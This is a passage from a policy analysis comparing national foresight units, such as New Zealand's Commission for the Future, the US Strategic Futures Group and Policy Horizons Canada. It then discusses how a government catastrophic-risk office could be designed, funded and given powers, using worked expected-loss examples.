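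Accounts of the closure differ. Menzies writes that the Commission angered the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, and the NZ Herald compares it to a messenger punished for bad news. Riddell, writing before the decision, gave more weight to the vagueness, but heard similar complaints about the Planning Council's reports. In *Planning Council to be reduced*, The Press reported that the government would cut the Council from 14 members to eight and shrink its budget, but let it keep choosing its own subjects and publishing its findings. The Council lasted until 1990, by Menzies' account, or 1991, according to the McGuinness Institute's *Revisiting tomorrow*. Vagueness alone therefore probably does not explain the Commission's closure. Politics seems to have mattered more, although ministers may also have found the Council's medium-term work easier to use.

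New Zealand has since made its departments responsible for looking ahead. A 2020 law requires each department head to produce a briefing on long-term trends, risks and policy options at least every three years. The first briefings date from 2022–23, according to a later article by Menzies. Ministers cannot end this duty by dismissing a few staff, so it should be harder to remove than the Commission was.

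### The US Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. It wrote *Global Trends*, a series of public reports, begun in 1997, that looked 15 to 20 years ahead and were meant to brief each incoming administration. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, earlier editions identified global pandemics as a possibility.

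On 20 August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, announced a reorganisation under its director, Tulsi Gabbard (ODNI, 2025). The office had nearly 2,000 staff in February and would have about 1,300 afterwards, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Gabbard eliminated the Strategic Futures Group and other parts of the office.

ODNI gave two reasons in a fact sheet. It accused the group of neglecting its purpose, and it said the draft 2025 report broke professional standards to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President’s national security priorities". Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends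 report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats their explanation.

Gabbard's office did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis was poor. Conflict with a president's priorities is not evidence that it was, since an honest report on the next twenty years will sometimes conflict with them. The group had also worked under Donald Trump during his first term. Maria Langan-Riekhof, whom Gabbard had dismissed in May, became its director in 2019, according to the International Business Times.

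The reorganisation also cut back the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which had dealt with weapons of mass destruction since 2005 and took on biosecurity in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans. A few years later, ODNI decided that action on global health fell well outside its core mission and began giving up the biosecurity work. It also told its research agency to concentrate on near-term problems rather than long-term concepts.

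*Global Trends* had some indirect influence because other governments used it in their own foresight. But nobody appears to have traced an American law or budget to the series, even though it was written for the president.

### Policy Horizons Canada

Policy Horizons Canada began in 1996 as a research secretariat in the Privy Council Office, Canada's centre of government, and became a foresight unit in 2010. It now reports to a minister through the top official of the employment department, so it is further from the prime minister than it was. It keeps a connection to the centre through its steering committee, which is co-chaired by a senior Privy Council official and includes the top officials for finance, health and the environment (Policy Horizons Canada, *About Us*).

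The unit publishes bleak scenarios. In one, Canadians in 2040 are so poor that some hunt and forage on public land without regard for the rules. The unit called this plausible but not desirable. However, it does not publish comments on the government's policy decisions, which may help explain why its bad news has caused less trouble than the New Zealand Commission's.

The Western Standard reports that the unit's budget has risen by 6% to C$3.8 million, including C$150,000 from Canada's electronic intelligence agency and C$65,000 from a research council. These transfers account for nearly all of the increase, so at least two other public bodies seem to think the unit is worth supporting.

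Policy Horizons was still operating in mid-2026, but its future is uncertain because its parent department is under a federal spending review, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *OGGO Committee briefing binder* (2026).

### The cases compared

The table gives staff numbers where known. "None known" means the published accounts do not mention a legal basis or a duty to respond.

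| Unit | Place and main customer | Legal basis and duty to respond | Openness | Best-documented policy effect | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | Prime minister's office; about 10 staff; serves top officials and ministries | No statute known; since 1997 ministries have had to review strategies against national scenarios | Publishes methods and essays but few results | By its own account, influenced a misinformation law | Since 2009, with forerunners in the 1990s |
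| Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, Singapore | Security secretariat in the prime minister's office; serves other agencies | None known | Low | None published | Unclear in 2026 |
| Foresight projects, UK | Science office outside the centre; about 20 staff; serves a sponsor department | No duty to act; progress reviews after one and three years | Full reports and an evaluation | Helped raise planned flood spending from £600 million to £800 million a year | Since 1994 |
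| Central horizon-scanning programme, UK | Cabinet Office; two staff; serves top officials | None known | Some papers public, minutes withheld | A group of directors to act on access to raw materials | 2013 to about 2017 |
| European Commission foresight | Secretariat-General and Joint Research Centre; serves Commission departments | Guidance for officials who draft laws | Reports and impact assessments public | Influenced the analysis in 15–20% of 219 impact assessments | Annual reports since 2020, except 2024 |
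| Strategic Futures Group, US | National Intelligence Council; serves new presidents | None known | Public report about every four years | None traced | Reports from 1997; closed 2025 |
| Commission for the Future, New Zealand | Statutory body; serves a minister, MPs and the public | Planning Act 1977; no duty to respond known | Duty to publish | None traced | 1977 to 1982 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Employment department; serves the federal government | None known | Publishes its studies | None traced | Since 1996; foresight unit since 2010 |

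Only the British flood project has a well-documented effect on a national budget. This may be partly because Foresight published its reports and paid for an evaluation, while Singapore's programmes may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. But publishing does not guarantee results, because the New Zealand and American units also published a lot and nobody has traced a decision to them.

A duty to look ahead is also weak if nobody enforces it. In 1974 the US House of Representatives told nearly all its standing committees to do forecasting in their own fields. People interviewed by the School of International Futures said that very few do, because nobody holds the committees to account. Finland has a stronger arrangement, in which each government sends parliament a report on the future and a permanent committee of MPs replies. Ministers therefore know that their report will get an answer,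 though the answer does not oblige them to spend anything.

### What the cross-country studies measured

The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) scores eight countries from 1 to 5 for the impact of foresight on policy. Canada, Finland and Singapore scored 5; the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States scored 4; and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates scored 3. The School, which also trains officials in foresight, reviewed published material, interviewed practitioners and held a workshop with more than 30 of them.

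These scores cannot show which arrangements work. The School used them to choose which countries to study, agreed them with the British office that commissioned the study, and described them as subjective. It also counted a system's ability to survive changes of government as part of its impact, so a long-lived system could score well without changing many policies. New Zealand scored 4, although it invested relatively little in formal foresight and short-term thinking still seemed to dominate its parliament, according to the School's case studies.

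The School cites Singapore's quick recovery from the global financial crisis as evidence that foresight is valuable. This is a poor example because large financial reserves and the revival of Asian trade could explain the recovery just as well.

In the Netherlands, a 2018 public health foresight study became the basis for the government's national health policy memorandum, and one of its scenarios served as the baseline for a national agreement on preventing disease. This looks like direct influence. As with the British flood project, a ministry had a policy document to write and could use the findings in it.

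In interviews published in 2024, 18 officials and consultants in Britain and Singapore credited simple toolkits, games, informal networks and senior sponsors with getting more civil servants to use foresight. The benefits they described were mostly indirect, such as a shared vocabulary and better questions. Most of them worked in foresight, and some were recruited through other interviewees, so sceptical officials were probably underrepresented. Even so, they acknowledged some problems. For example, British officials did not use the government's foresight toolkit for the national risk assessment, because the assessment looked only a few years ahead.

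### Closeness to power

The School concluded that units near the centre of power had more influence, and Singapore's experience seems to support this. But in Britain, the Foresight programme helped to raise the flood budget even though it sat outside the centre, while the Cabinet Office programme left few visible results. The School's interviewees said that departments often found central units out of touch with day-to-day policymaking. A unit in the prime minister's office can get a report to the right people, but another department usually has to find the staff and money to act on it.

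A unit's closeness to a leader also makes it easier for the leader to abolish. Edward Heath, a Conservative prime minister, created Britain's Central Policy Review Staff in 1971, and another Conservative, Margaret Thatcher, abolished it in 1983. The official file on its final years, listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013), records her dissatisfaction with it. The Strategic Futures Group, which wrote for presidents, was also closed by a presidential appointee.

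Every successful unit near the centre of government seems to need a go-between as well. The School found that a powerful individual played this part in Singapore and Malaysia, and that the Privy Council Office played it in Canada. Canada's arrangement looks safer because it does not depend on one person staying in the job.

### Champions

Senior champions are good at getting foresight started. Peter Ho spent decades promoting it in Singapore, and Riddell attributed the creation of New Zealand's Commission largely to the enthusiasm of its chairman, the chemistry professor James Duncan. But Duncan's Commission lasted only five years. After it closed, he founded a private trust that continued its work on a smaller scale until 2012.

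Support from a senior official explains results less well. David King, as chief scientific adviser, backed all eight British Foresight projects that evaluators assessed in 2008, yet only one clearly affected the Treasury's plans. Jeremy Heywood, the country's top civil servant, championed the 2013 programme, but it faded within a few years.

Systems that rely on one person or one government can also collapse quickly. Malaysia's foresight owed much to a long-serving science adviser. In 2018, after a change of government, the country lost the adviser's office and a national plan for 2050. The School judged the main Dutch institutions strong enough to last without a particular champion. One of them, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, started as a temporary body in 1972 and became permanent by law six years later.

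### Timing and ownership

Good timing helped the British projects on flooding and obesity, which finished just before the government wrote strategies on those subjects. The European Commission's timing has been worse. Its 2026 foresight report had not appeared when the Commission adopted its plans for the following year. The Strategic Futures Group timed its reports for the start of each presidential term, but nobody has traced a decision to them. A well-timed report is most useful when its reader already has a particular decision to make.

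Policy Horizons partly solved the problem of not knowing what officials will care about next. It began studying social trends when Canadian officials were mainly interested in the economy and national security, so it had evidence and advice ready when they began to worry about social trends too. A catastrophic-risk office could prepare in the same way, since nobody can predict when ministers will become interested in catastrophic risks.

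Ownership fits the cases better than any other explanation. Almost every well-documented effect involved a department or team that accepted the problem as its own. Britain's environment department took responsibility for floods and its health department for obesity, and Singapore's vaccine-planning group had a purchase to advise on. By contrast, New Zealand's Commission addressed a minister, MPs and the whole public, and Britain's 2013 work on emerging technologies had no obvious owner. People the School interviewed thought New Zealand had responded quickly to COVID-19 partly because it had already assigned a lead agency to each threat.

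Even so, ownership does not guarantee much. Britain's transport department funded research after a Foresight project on intelligent infrastructure, but the project had almost disappeared within two years. Ownership may also be partly a sign that action was coming anyway. For instance, the head of futures at Britain's defence ministry says that its 2018 report on global trends informed a review that raised defence spending, but the ministry surely wanted the extra money regardless.

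### Money

A link to budgets is the rarest of the supposed causes of success. The British flood researchers gave the Treasury a rough figure it could put in a budget, but none of the three new cases includes anything comparable.

The cross-country evidence on budgets is inconsistent. The School reports finding no finance ministry that uses its powers to make governments look further ahead when deciding where to invest, but it also describes a unit in Singapore's finance ministry whose job is to build foresight into budgeting. Both can be true if the unit only gives advice, but the School does not explain the difference.

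Singapore's early purchase of COVID-19 vaccines is the other clear case of a scan that led to spending, but the pandemic had already begun.

### Outside challenge

British Foresight relied heavily on outside scientists, while only civil servants sat on the senior groups of the 2013 programme. Foresight's flood project produced a national model and costed options, whereas the later programme mostly produced short papers. But Foresight also had far more staff and money, so outside expertise does not explain all of the difference. Even good outside advice can go unused for years, as some of the 2012 panel's advice on rare disasters did.

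Independence can also be politically dangerous. New Zealand's Commission was among the more independent units, and its former chief executive's public criticism probably damaged it. Gabbard abolished both the Strategic Futures Group and an External Research Council of senior advisers, accusing the council's members of bringing partisan views into intelligence work. Policy Horizons is more cautious and has academics on a steering committee that officials chair.

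A unit is of little use in finding neglected dangers if it never contradicts the government, but criticising ministers in public may get it closed before it finds any.

### Survival

Policy Horizons counts its continued existence as one measure of its influence, along with demand for its work and feedback from officials. Survival shows that somebody with power was willing to keep funding the unit, but not that the unit changed anything. Policy Horizons and its forerunners have lasted thirty years, yet nobody has publicly traced a law or budget to them. Singapore's vaccine group was only temporary, but it helped decide which vaccines the country bought.

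The units that have lasted in Britain, Canada and Singapore all train civil servants, help departments with their own projects and rarely criticise government policy in public, so many officials find them useful and few feel threatened by them. The same habits may also make the units less likely to press an unwelcome warning, though eight cases are far too few to prove it.

Ruling parties sometimes close units they created. Muldoon's government created and abolished the New Zealand Commission, and the Conservatives did the same with the Central Policy Review Staff. A unit can therefore lose support simply because a new leader takes over or the current one becomes annoyed with it.

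Legal protection failed in New Zealand but seems to have helped in the Netherlands. Having its own money may protect a unit better. Sitra, a Finnish foresight organisation founded in 1967, has its own fund and reports to parliament, so it does not have to persuade the finance ministry to fund it every year. The School thinks such funds are generally safer than ordinary budgets, although governments can still cut them.

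An office's survival matters more for catastrophic risks than for most subjects, because catastrophes are so rare. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 5% chance of happening within five years, which is how long New Zealand's Commission lasted, and about a 26% chance within thirty. Most short-lived offices would therefore close before the disaster they were preparing for, and ministers looking for savings would see several years of spending on something that had not happened.

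## What a catastrophic-risk office can copy and what it must add

Researchers and official inquiries have proposed several kinds of catastrophic-risk office, most of them modelled more on banks and parliamentary watchdogs than on foresight units. All of them still need foresight, because someone has to identify the risks and describe their possible effects. The proposals differ mainly in what should happen once that is done.

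### What the proposals ask for

*Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) describes the most detailed design for Britain. It applies to government a system that banks often use, in which some staff manage risks, others oversee them, and auditors check both groups.

The first line would be eight units of two to six civil servants inside departments. The health department would have one on biological security, for instance, and the business department one on AI. The second line would be a Chief Risk Officer with a central office, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans. Ord's *Three lines of defence*, an earlier version for a House of Lords inquiry, gave this role to a deputy national security adviser with ten staff. The third line would be an independent institute of 13 people outside government, which would advise the Chief Risk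 Officer and audit the system.

The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, and the Chief Risk Officer would spend about half of that on initial projects. This money could pay for studies, training and a team to test cyber defences, but not for large stockpiles. Ord writes that Britain needs better incentives to act on foresight as well as better tools, which fits the record of its foresight units.

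In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) compare eight possible structures for an extreme-risk office in New Zealand. They want the office to look ahead, compare all extreme risks centrally and coordinate the response, while remaining open, adaptable, accountable and outside party politics. They favour a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, perhaps working with a committee of MPs. The commissioner would have a legal mandate, guaranteed funding and a duty to report. They think another Commission for the Future would be too far from the centre of government.

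These proposals give foresight units mixed reviews. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* lists future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the UK among recent successes, but it means only that governments created them. Boyd and Wilson list both Singapore units and the British Government Office for Science among foreign examples, and judge that all the examples fall short of what extreme risks require. A mandate to think about the future may not be enough. Wales has a commissioner with legal powers to represent future generations, but Boyd and Wilson found only three documents on the commissioner's website that contained the word "catastrophic" and none that contained "existential".

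Since the pandemic, official bodies in Britain have made similar proposals. The main recommendation of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* was a single independent body, set up by law, to advise the government on preparing for the largest emergencies. The UK Government had already put off a decision on a Chief Risk Officer in 2022, and in January 2025 ministers avoided committing to the new body too (Markson, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, 2025). In November 2026 a Lords committee was still asking for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer of the highest civil service rank (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

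### What the existing units can teach

The table compares the jobs a catastrophic-risk office would need to perform with the best available examples. Some examples come from emergency planners and regulators, because foresight units do not do all of these jobs.

| Function | Example worth copying | What the office would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures discusses new signals every week and researches some in depth | A regular search for extreme dangers, including ones no ministry has asked about |
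| Assessment | The British flood project compared the rough costs of acting and of doing nothing | Comparable estimates for disasters that have never happened |
| Challenge | The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board can give a draft impact assessment a negative opinion | A right to test emergency plans and get an answer |
| Assigning risk owners | Britain's national risk assessment gives each listed risk to a department or other public body | A way to place a risk that nobody wants |
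| Funding | Singapore's vaccine group advised on a purchase the government was ready to make | A firm decision about money before the disaster starts |
| Exercises | Britain plans a large national exercise every year | Harder scenarios, and proof that somebody fixed the faults |
| Audit | British Foresight reviewed its projects after one and three years and paid for an outside evaluation | Regular outside checks on whether the country is better protected |

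Scanning is the easiest function to copy, and some existing government scanning already covers catastrophes. *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy* (Heng, 2023) reports that the futures team in Britain's environment department works on ecological collapse and "rogue" geoengineering. Catastrophic risk can still sound unserious to officials. When Heng raised AI and existential risk with civil servants, one response was to ask whether this was something like the Terminator films.

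Foresight units often question officials' assumptions but rarely test emergency plans, which is a job for red teams. In its January 2025 reply to the inquiry, the UK Government described a defence ministry team that brings together red teams from across government. Boyd and Wilson think red teams might have exposed the weaknesses in New Zealand's pandemic plans, which focused on influenza. Decision-makers there had not considered closing the border, although this turned out to be one of their most effective measures.

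None of the units in Singapore, London or Brussels can make a minister responsible for a risk, so they tend to pass over risks that no minister wants to take on. Ord's proposed Chief Risk Officer would have this unusual power, but in Britain the prime minister decides what ministers are responsible for and would probably not hand that decision to an official. A more realistic option is to let the office name a provisional owner for a risk, whom the prime minister must confirm or replace by a set date.

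Emergency planners already run exercises that the office could build on. Britain scheduled one large exercise a year from 2024 to 2028 and chose a pandemic caused by a new disease for 2025. The inquiry wanted a pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied that it had to leave room for other risks and that a public report on the largest exercises could take up to 12 months. Scenario writers could make these exercises harder, for example by adding a cyber-attack during the pandemic. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises current plans for mostly dealing with one emergency at a time.

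Some auditing of government resilience work also exists already. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, for example, questioned resilience officials about a National Audit Office report on extreme weather. Extending such audits to extreme risks would probably cost less than creating a new institute, and governments find it harder to abolish an established auditor. Boyd and Wilson caution that extreme risks would be one subject among many for auditors, who would also have to learn to look further ahead.

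Ord's institute would have the right specialists, but it would often be judging its own advice. It would advise the Chief Risk Officer, audit the results and supply the chair of the committee that oversees that officer. It would be better to split advice and oversight between two separate bodies.

### What a budget claim needs

A minister choosing between a new hospital and protection from a disaster that may never come will want to know what the protection is worth. Economists usually answer by calculating the expected loss, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

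As an invented example, suppose a country has a 0.5% chance each year of a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic and costs £1 trillion. Its expected loss is £5 billion a year. Stricter inspections would cost £200 million a year and cut the chance by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45%. This would reduce the expected loss by £500 million a year, £300 million more than the inspections cost. Ord's £4.14 million project fund would cover about 2% of the £200 million.

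A foresight unit could do some of the groundwork by writing a scenario in which the accident happens, tracing the damage through hospitals and trade, and asking whether inspections would still work if the riskiest research moved abroad. But the Treasury would still need a probability to get from the scenario to £500 million. It could not get one by counting scenarios, because the writers chose them for their differences and not because they were equally likely. If the accident happened in one scenario out of four, counting would wrongly give it a 25% chance and make the inspections look worth £25 billion a year.

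The British flood project largely avoided this problem because floods are common enough for researchers to estimate average annual damage in each scenario. Nobody has comparable records for an engineered pandemic.

Officials who estimate the probability may still get it badly wrong. The next table uses the same invented costs and changes only the probability.

| True yearly chance | Expected saving per year | Result after paying £200 million |
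|---|---|---|
| 5% | £5 billion | £4.8 billion gain |
| 0.5% | £500 million | £300 million gain |
| 0.05% | £50 million | £150 million loss |

A tenfold error can thus turn a good investment into a bad one, and errors that large are plausible. Founders Pledge quotes one estimate of 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century and another of between 0.1% and 1%. The effect of the inspections is also uncertain, and if they cut the chance by a hundredth rather than a tenth, the expected saving again falls to £50 million.

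The calculation is still useful because it shows officials which disagreements matter. The inspections break even if the yearly chance of an accident is 0.2%, or one accident in 500 years on average. They are worthwhile at either 0.5% or 0.8%, so officials do not have to settle which is right. If most credible estimates are above 0.2%, officials have a good case for paying for the inspections. If the estimates fall on both sides of 0.2%, they might start with the most dangerous laboratories while they look for better evidence.

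Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a calculation of this kind for the United States. They consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. On cautious assumptions, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade would be worth at least $646 billion. If the cut were ten times smaller, it would be worth about $65 billion, and the measures would fail the cost-benefit test.

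Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, but they support even the lower figure mainly with a thought experiment. Readers imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it.

Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics is firmer. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1%. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. A catastrophic-risk office could use the same method wherever smaller versions of a disaster happen more often. The method would be harder to use for AI, because small incidents may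 be poor evidence of the chance of a very large one.

Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, warns against relying too heavily on highly speculative probability estimates. He and Ord both recommend vulnerability assessments, which examine how exposed a country is and how good its defences are. Officials can count masks and test backup generators without knowing any odds, but they cannot set priorities from vulnerability alone. Britain would be extremely vulnerable to both a large asteroid and an engineered pandemic. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from an asteroid and one in 30 from an engineered pandemic. Even if the pandemic figure is a hundred times too high, a pandemic is still far more likely to cause such a catastrophe.

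The office would therefore need forecasters as well as scenario writers. Ord recommends research into forecasting that uses numerical predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. He cites the Office for Budget Responsibility as a model because it reports each year on how well its economic forecasts matched events. A bad record on small, short-term questions would be a reason to ignore a forecaster's estimate of a one-in-500-year disaster, though a good record would not prove that the forecaster can judge such a risk.

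The COVID-19 inquiry similarly asked the government to publish, at least every three years, a cost-benefit analysis of accepting the largest risks compared with acting on them. In its reply, the government promised to keep making an annual statement to Parliament but did not commit to the analysis.

### Does the office need powers?

A government could quickly set up a small advisory unit at the centre without a new law. Ten people could scan for extreme risks, brief the prime minister and bring ministries together, much as Singapore's Centre does. Ministers would stay free to weigh a remote disaster against schools and pensions, which is part of what voters elect them to do. The unit would also meet little opposition because it would not threaten anyone's budget. According to Heng, some scholars would count greater awareness of existential risk as a success in itself, because civil servants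 have so little time to act on it.

Britain tried something like this in 2013, but the programme left few visible results. Awareness of a risk helps only if someone acts on it, and a futures consultant told Heng that futurists tend to be bad at linking their work to outcomes. Independence alone would not solve this. The inquiry's proposed body would be independent and have a basis in law, but it would still only give advice. Boyd and Wilson admit that governments could ignore their commissioner, as they sometimes seem to ignore New Zealand's existing commissioner for the environment.

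Others would leave the job to departments, which have the staff, the money and the legal authority. Britain has generally taken this view. The Civil Service's *Risk management in government* (2017) introduced a framework that expressly did not aim to centralise risk management. The Ministry of Defence has had its own Chief Risk Officer, according to Civil Service Careers' *Working for the Government Risk Profession*. The early weeks of COVID-19 in Singapore support this view, because the health ministry noticed the outbreak and could act at once.

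A central body might also make it less clear who is responsible. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, calls the three-lines system a force for good but says that it has contributed to "siloed knowledge" and disputes over accountability. Ord's version would add ten units and bodies to a British system where the Lords committee found that dozens of committees, strategies and plans already overlap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for fewer structures.

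Departments are good at managing the risks they recognise as their own. Boyd and Wilson argue that departments will never be enough for extreme risks, because daily work comes first and each department thinks its own risks are important. A health department can decide how many masks to store, but it cannot judge whether masks matter more than protecting the electricity grid from a solar storm. Ord accepts much of the case for departments, since the first line in his design works inside them. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone should be able to press a department that does too little.

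The argument for giving the office powers is that advice works worst when no ministry wants responsibility for a risk, and catastrophic risks are especially likely to be unwanted. A minister who pays for protection will probably have left office before it proves useful, if it ever does. Even a modest power, such as requiring ministers to respond to the office's advice, could help. Suppose the office finds that the country has enough masks for only two weeks of a severe pandemic. The health minister would have 90 days either to publish a plan with a budget or to reject the advice and explain why. If the health and business ministries each said that masks were the other's job, a cabinet committee would have to decide. Ministers could still refuse, but the public would know who had refused and why.

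British officials already know arrangements of this kind. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2021), the government's guide to managing risk, includes a "comply or explain" rule and an annex on three lines of defence. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) describes the government's public dashboard for the inquiry's recommendations. A similar dashboard could list each of the office's warnings, with its owner and the reply.

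Departments with a duty to respond to the office's findings would learn to write polite, empty replies. Officials in Brussels can already add a standard sentence about foresight to an impact assessment. The office could limit empty replies by requiring responses to only a few serious findings a year, and auditors could check whether departments had done what they promised, such as stocking masks in a warehouse.

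A power to compel spending is much harder to defend. In the inspections example, a tenfold error would waste £150 million a year, and an unelected official should not be able to impose that on a minister. Such a power would also give ministers a strong reason to close the office. A duty to respond that leaves spending to ministers therefore looks like the best compromise. The evidence for it is indirect, because none of the foresight units in Singapore, London or Brussels is known to have been backed by such a duty.

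### What transfers poorly

A catastrophic-risk office may never see the event it exists to prevent, so it may not be able to learn from past events as flood planners do. In the invented example, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the yearly risk is 0.5% and 99% if it is 0.05%. Twenty such years would therefore be little evidence of whether the inspections were worth buying.

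Shulman and Thornley suggest learning from near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and from statistical models and trends in technology. The office could, for instance, collect reports of laboratory accidents that infected a single worker and study what stopped the infection from spreading. Foresight units have needed this less because they mostly study gradual change or disasters with a long record.

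Secrecy is also a bigger problem for a catastrophic-risk office than for a foresight unit. A detailed account of how to spread an engineered virus might help someone cause harm, while a scenario about ageing or floods would not. Boyd and Wilson accept that governments must hide some material, but want national risk registers to be mostly public, because a government that has published a risk comes under pressure to reduce it or explain why it accepts it. New Zealand's register was secret when they wrote. An office could publish the size of a gap and the minister's reply, withhold the methods of attack, and let a few auditors with security clearance read the unpublished material.

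Many catastrophes could begin in another country. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* that no country can be truly resilient to global risks in isolation. British inspectors, for example, cannot prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory. The foresight units offer little guidance on preventing catastrophes abroad because they mostly help one government adapt to events elsewhere. Boyd and Wilson advise New Zealand to concentrate on risks that could start there and on surviving those that start abroad.

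Cooperation can make more measures worth paying for. Suppose an international inspection scheme would cost £800 million a year and save Britain an expected £500 million. Britain would lose money by paying for it alone. If a second country gained as much, the two could split the cost and each come out £100 million ahead, although each would rather the other paid. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord proposes annual meetings where national chief risk officers would compare their risk assessments. But these officers, like the EU's "Ministers for the Future", could not oblige any government to pay.

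Giving an office both independence and access is also hard, because officials close to ministers may avoid unwelcome subjects. Ord proposes that the Chief Risk Officer report both to the cabinet secretary and to an independent chair. Chief risk officers in many companies have similar dual reporting lines. This would give some protection, but a risk committee could not dismiss a prime minister the way a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. Boyd and Wilson put their commissioner in Parliament and accept that ministers may not listen.

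A government could instead divide the work between a central office, which would see plans and budgets early, and a separate auditor, which would report to parliament. The office's staff might still leave out warnings, but they would know that the auditor might later publish them.
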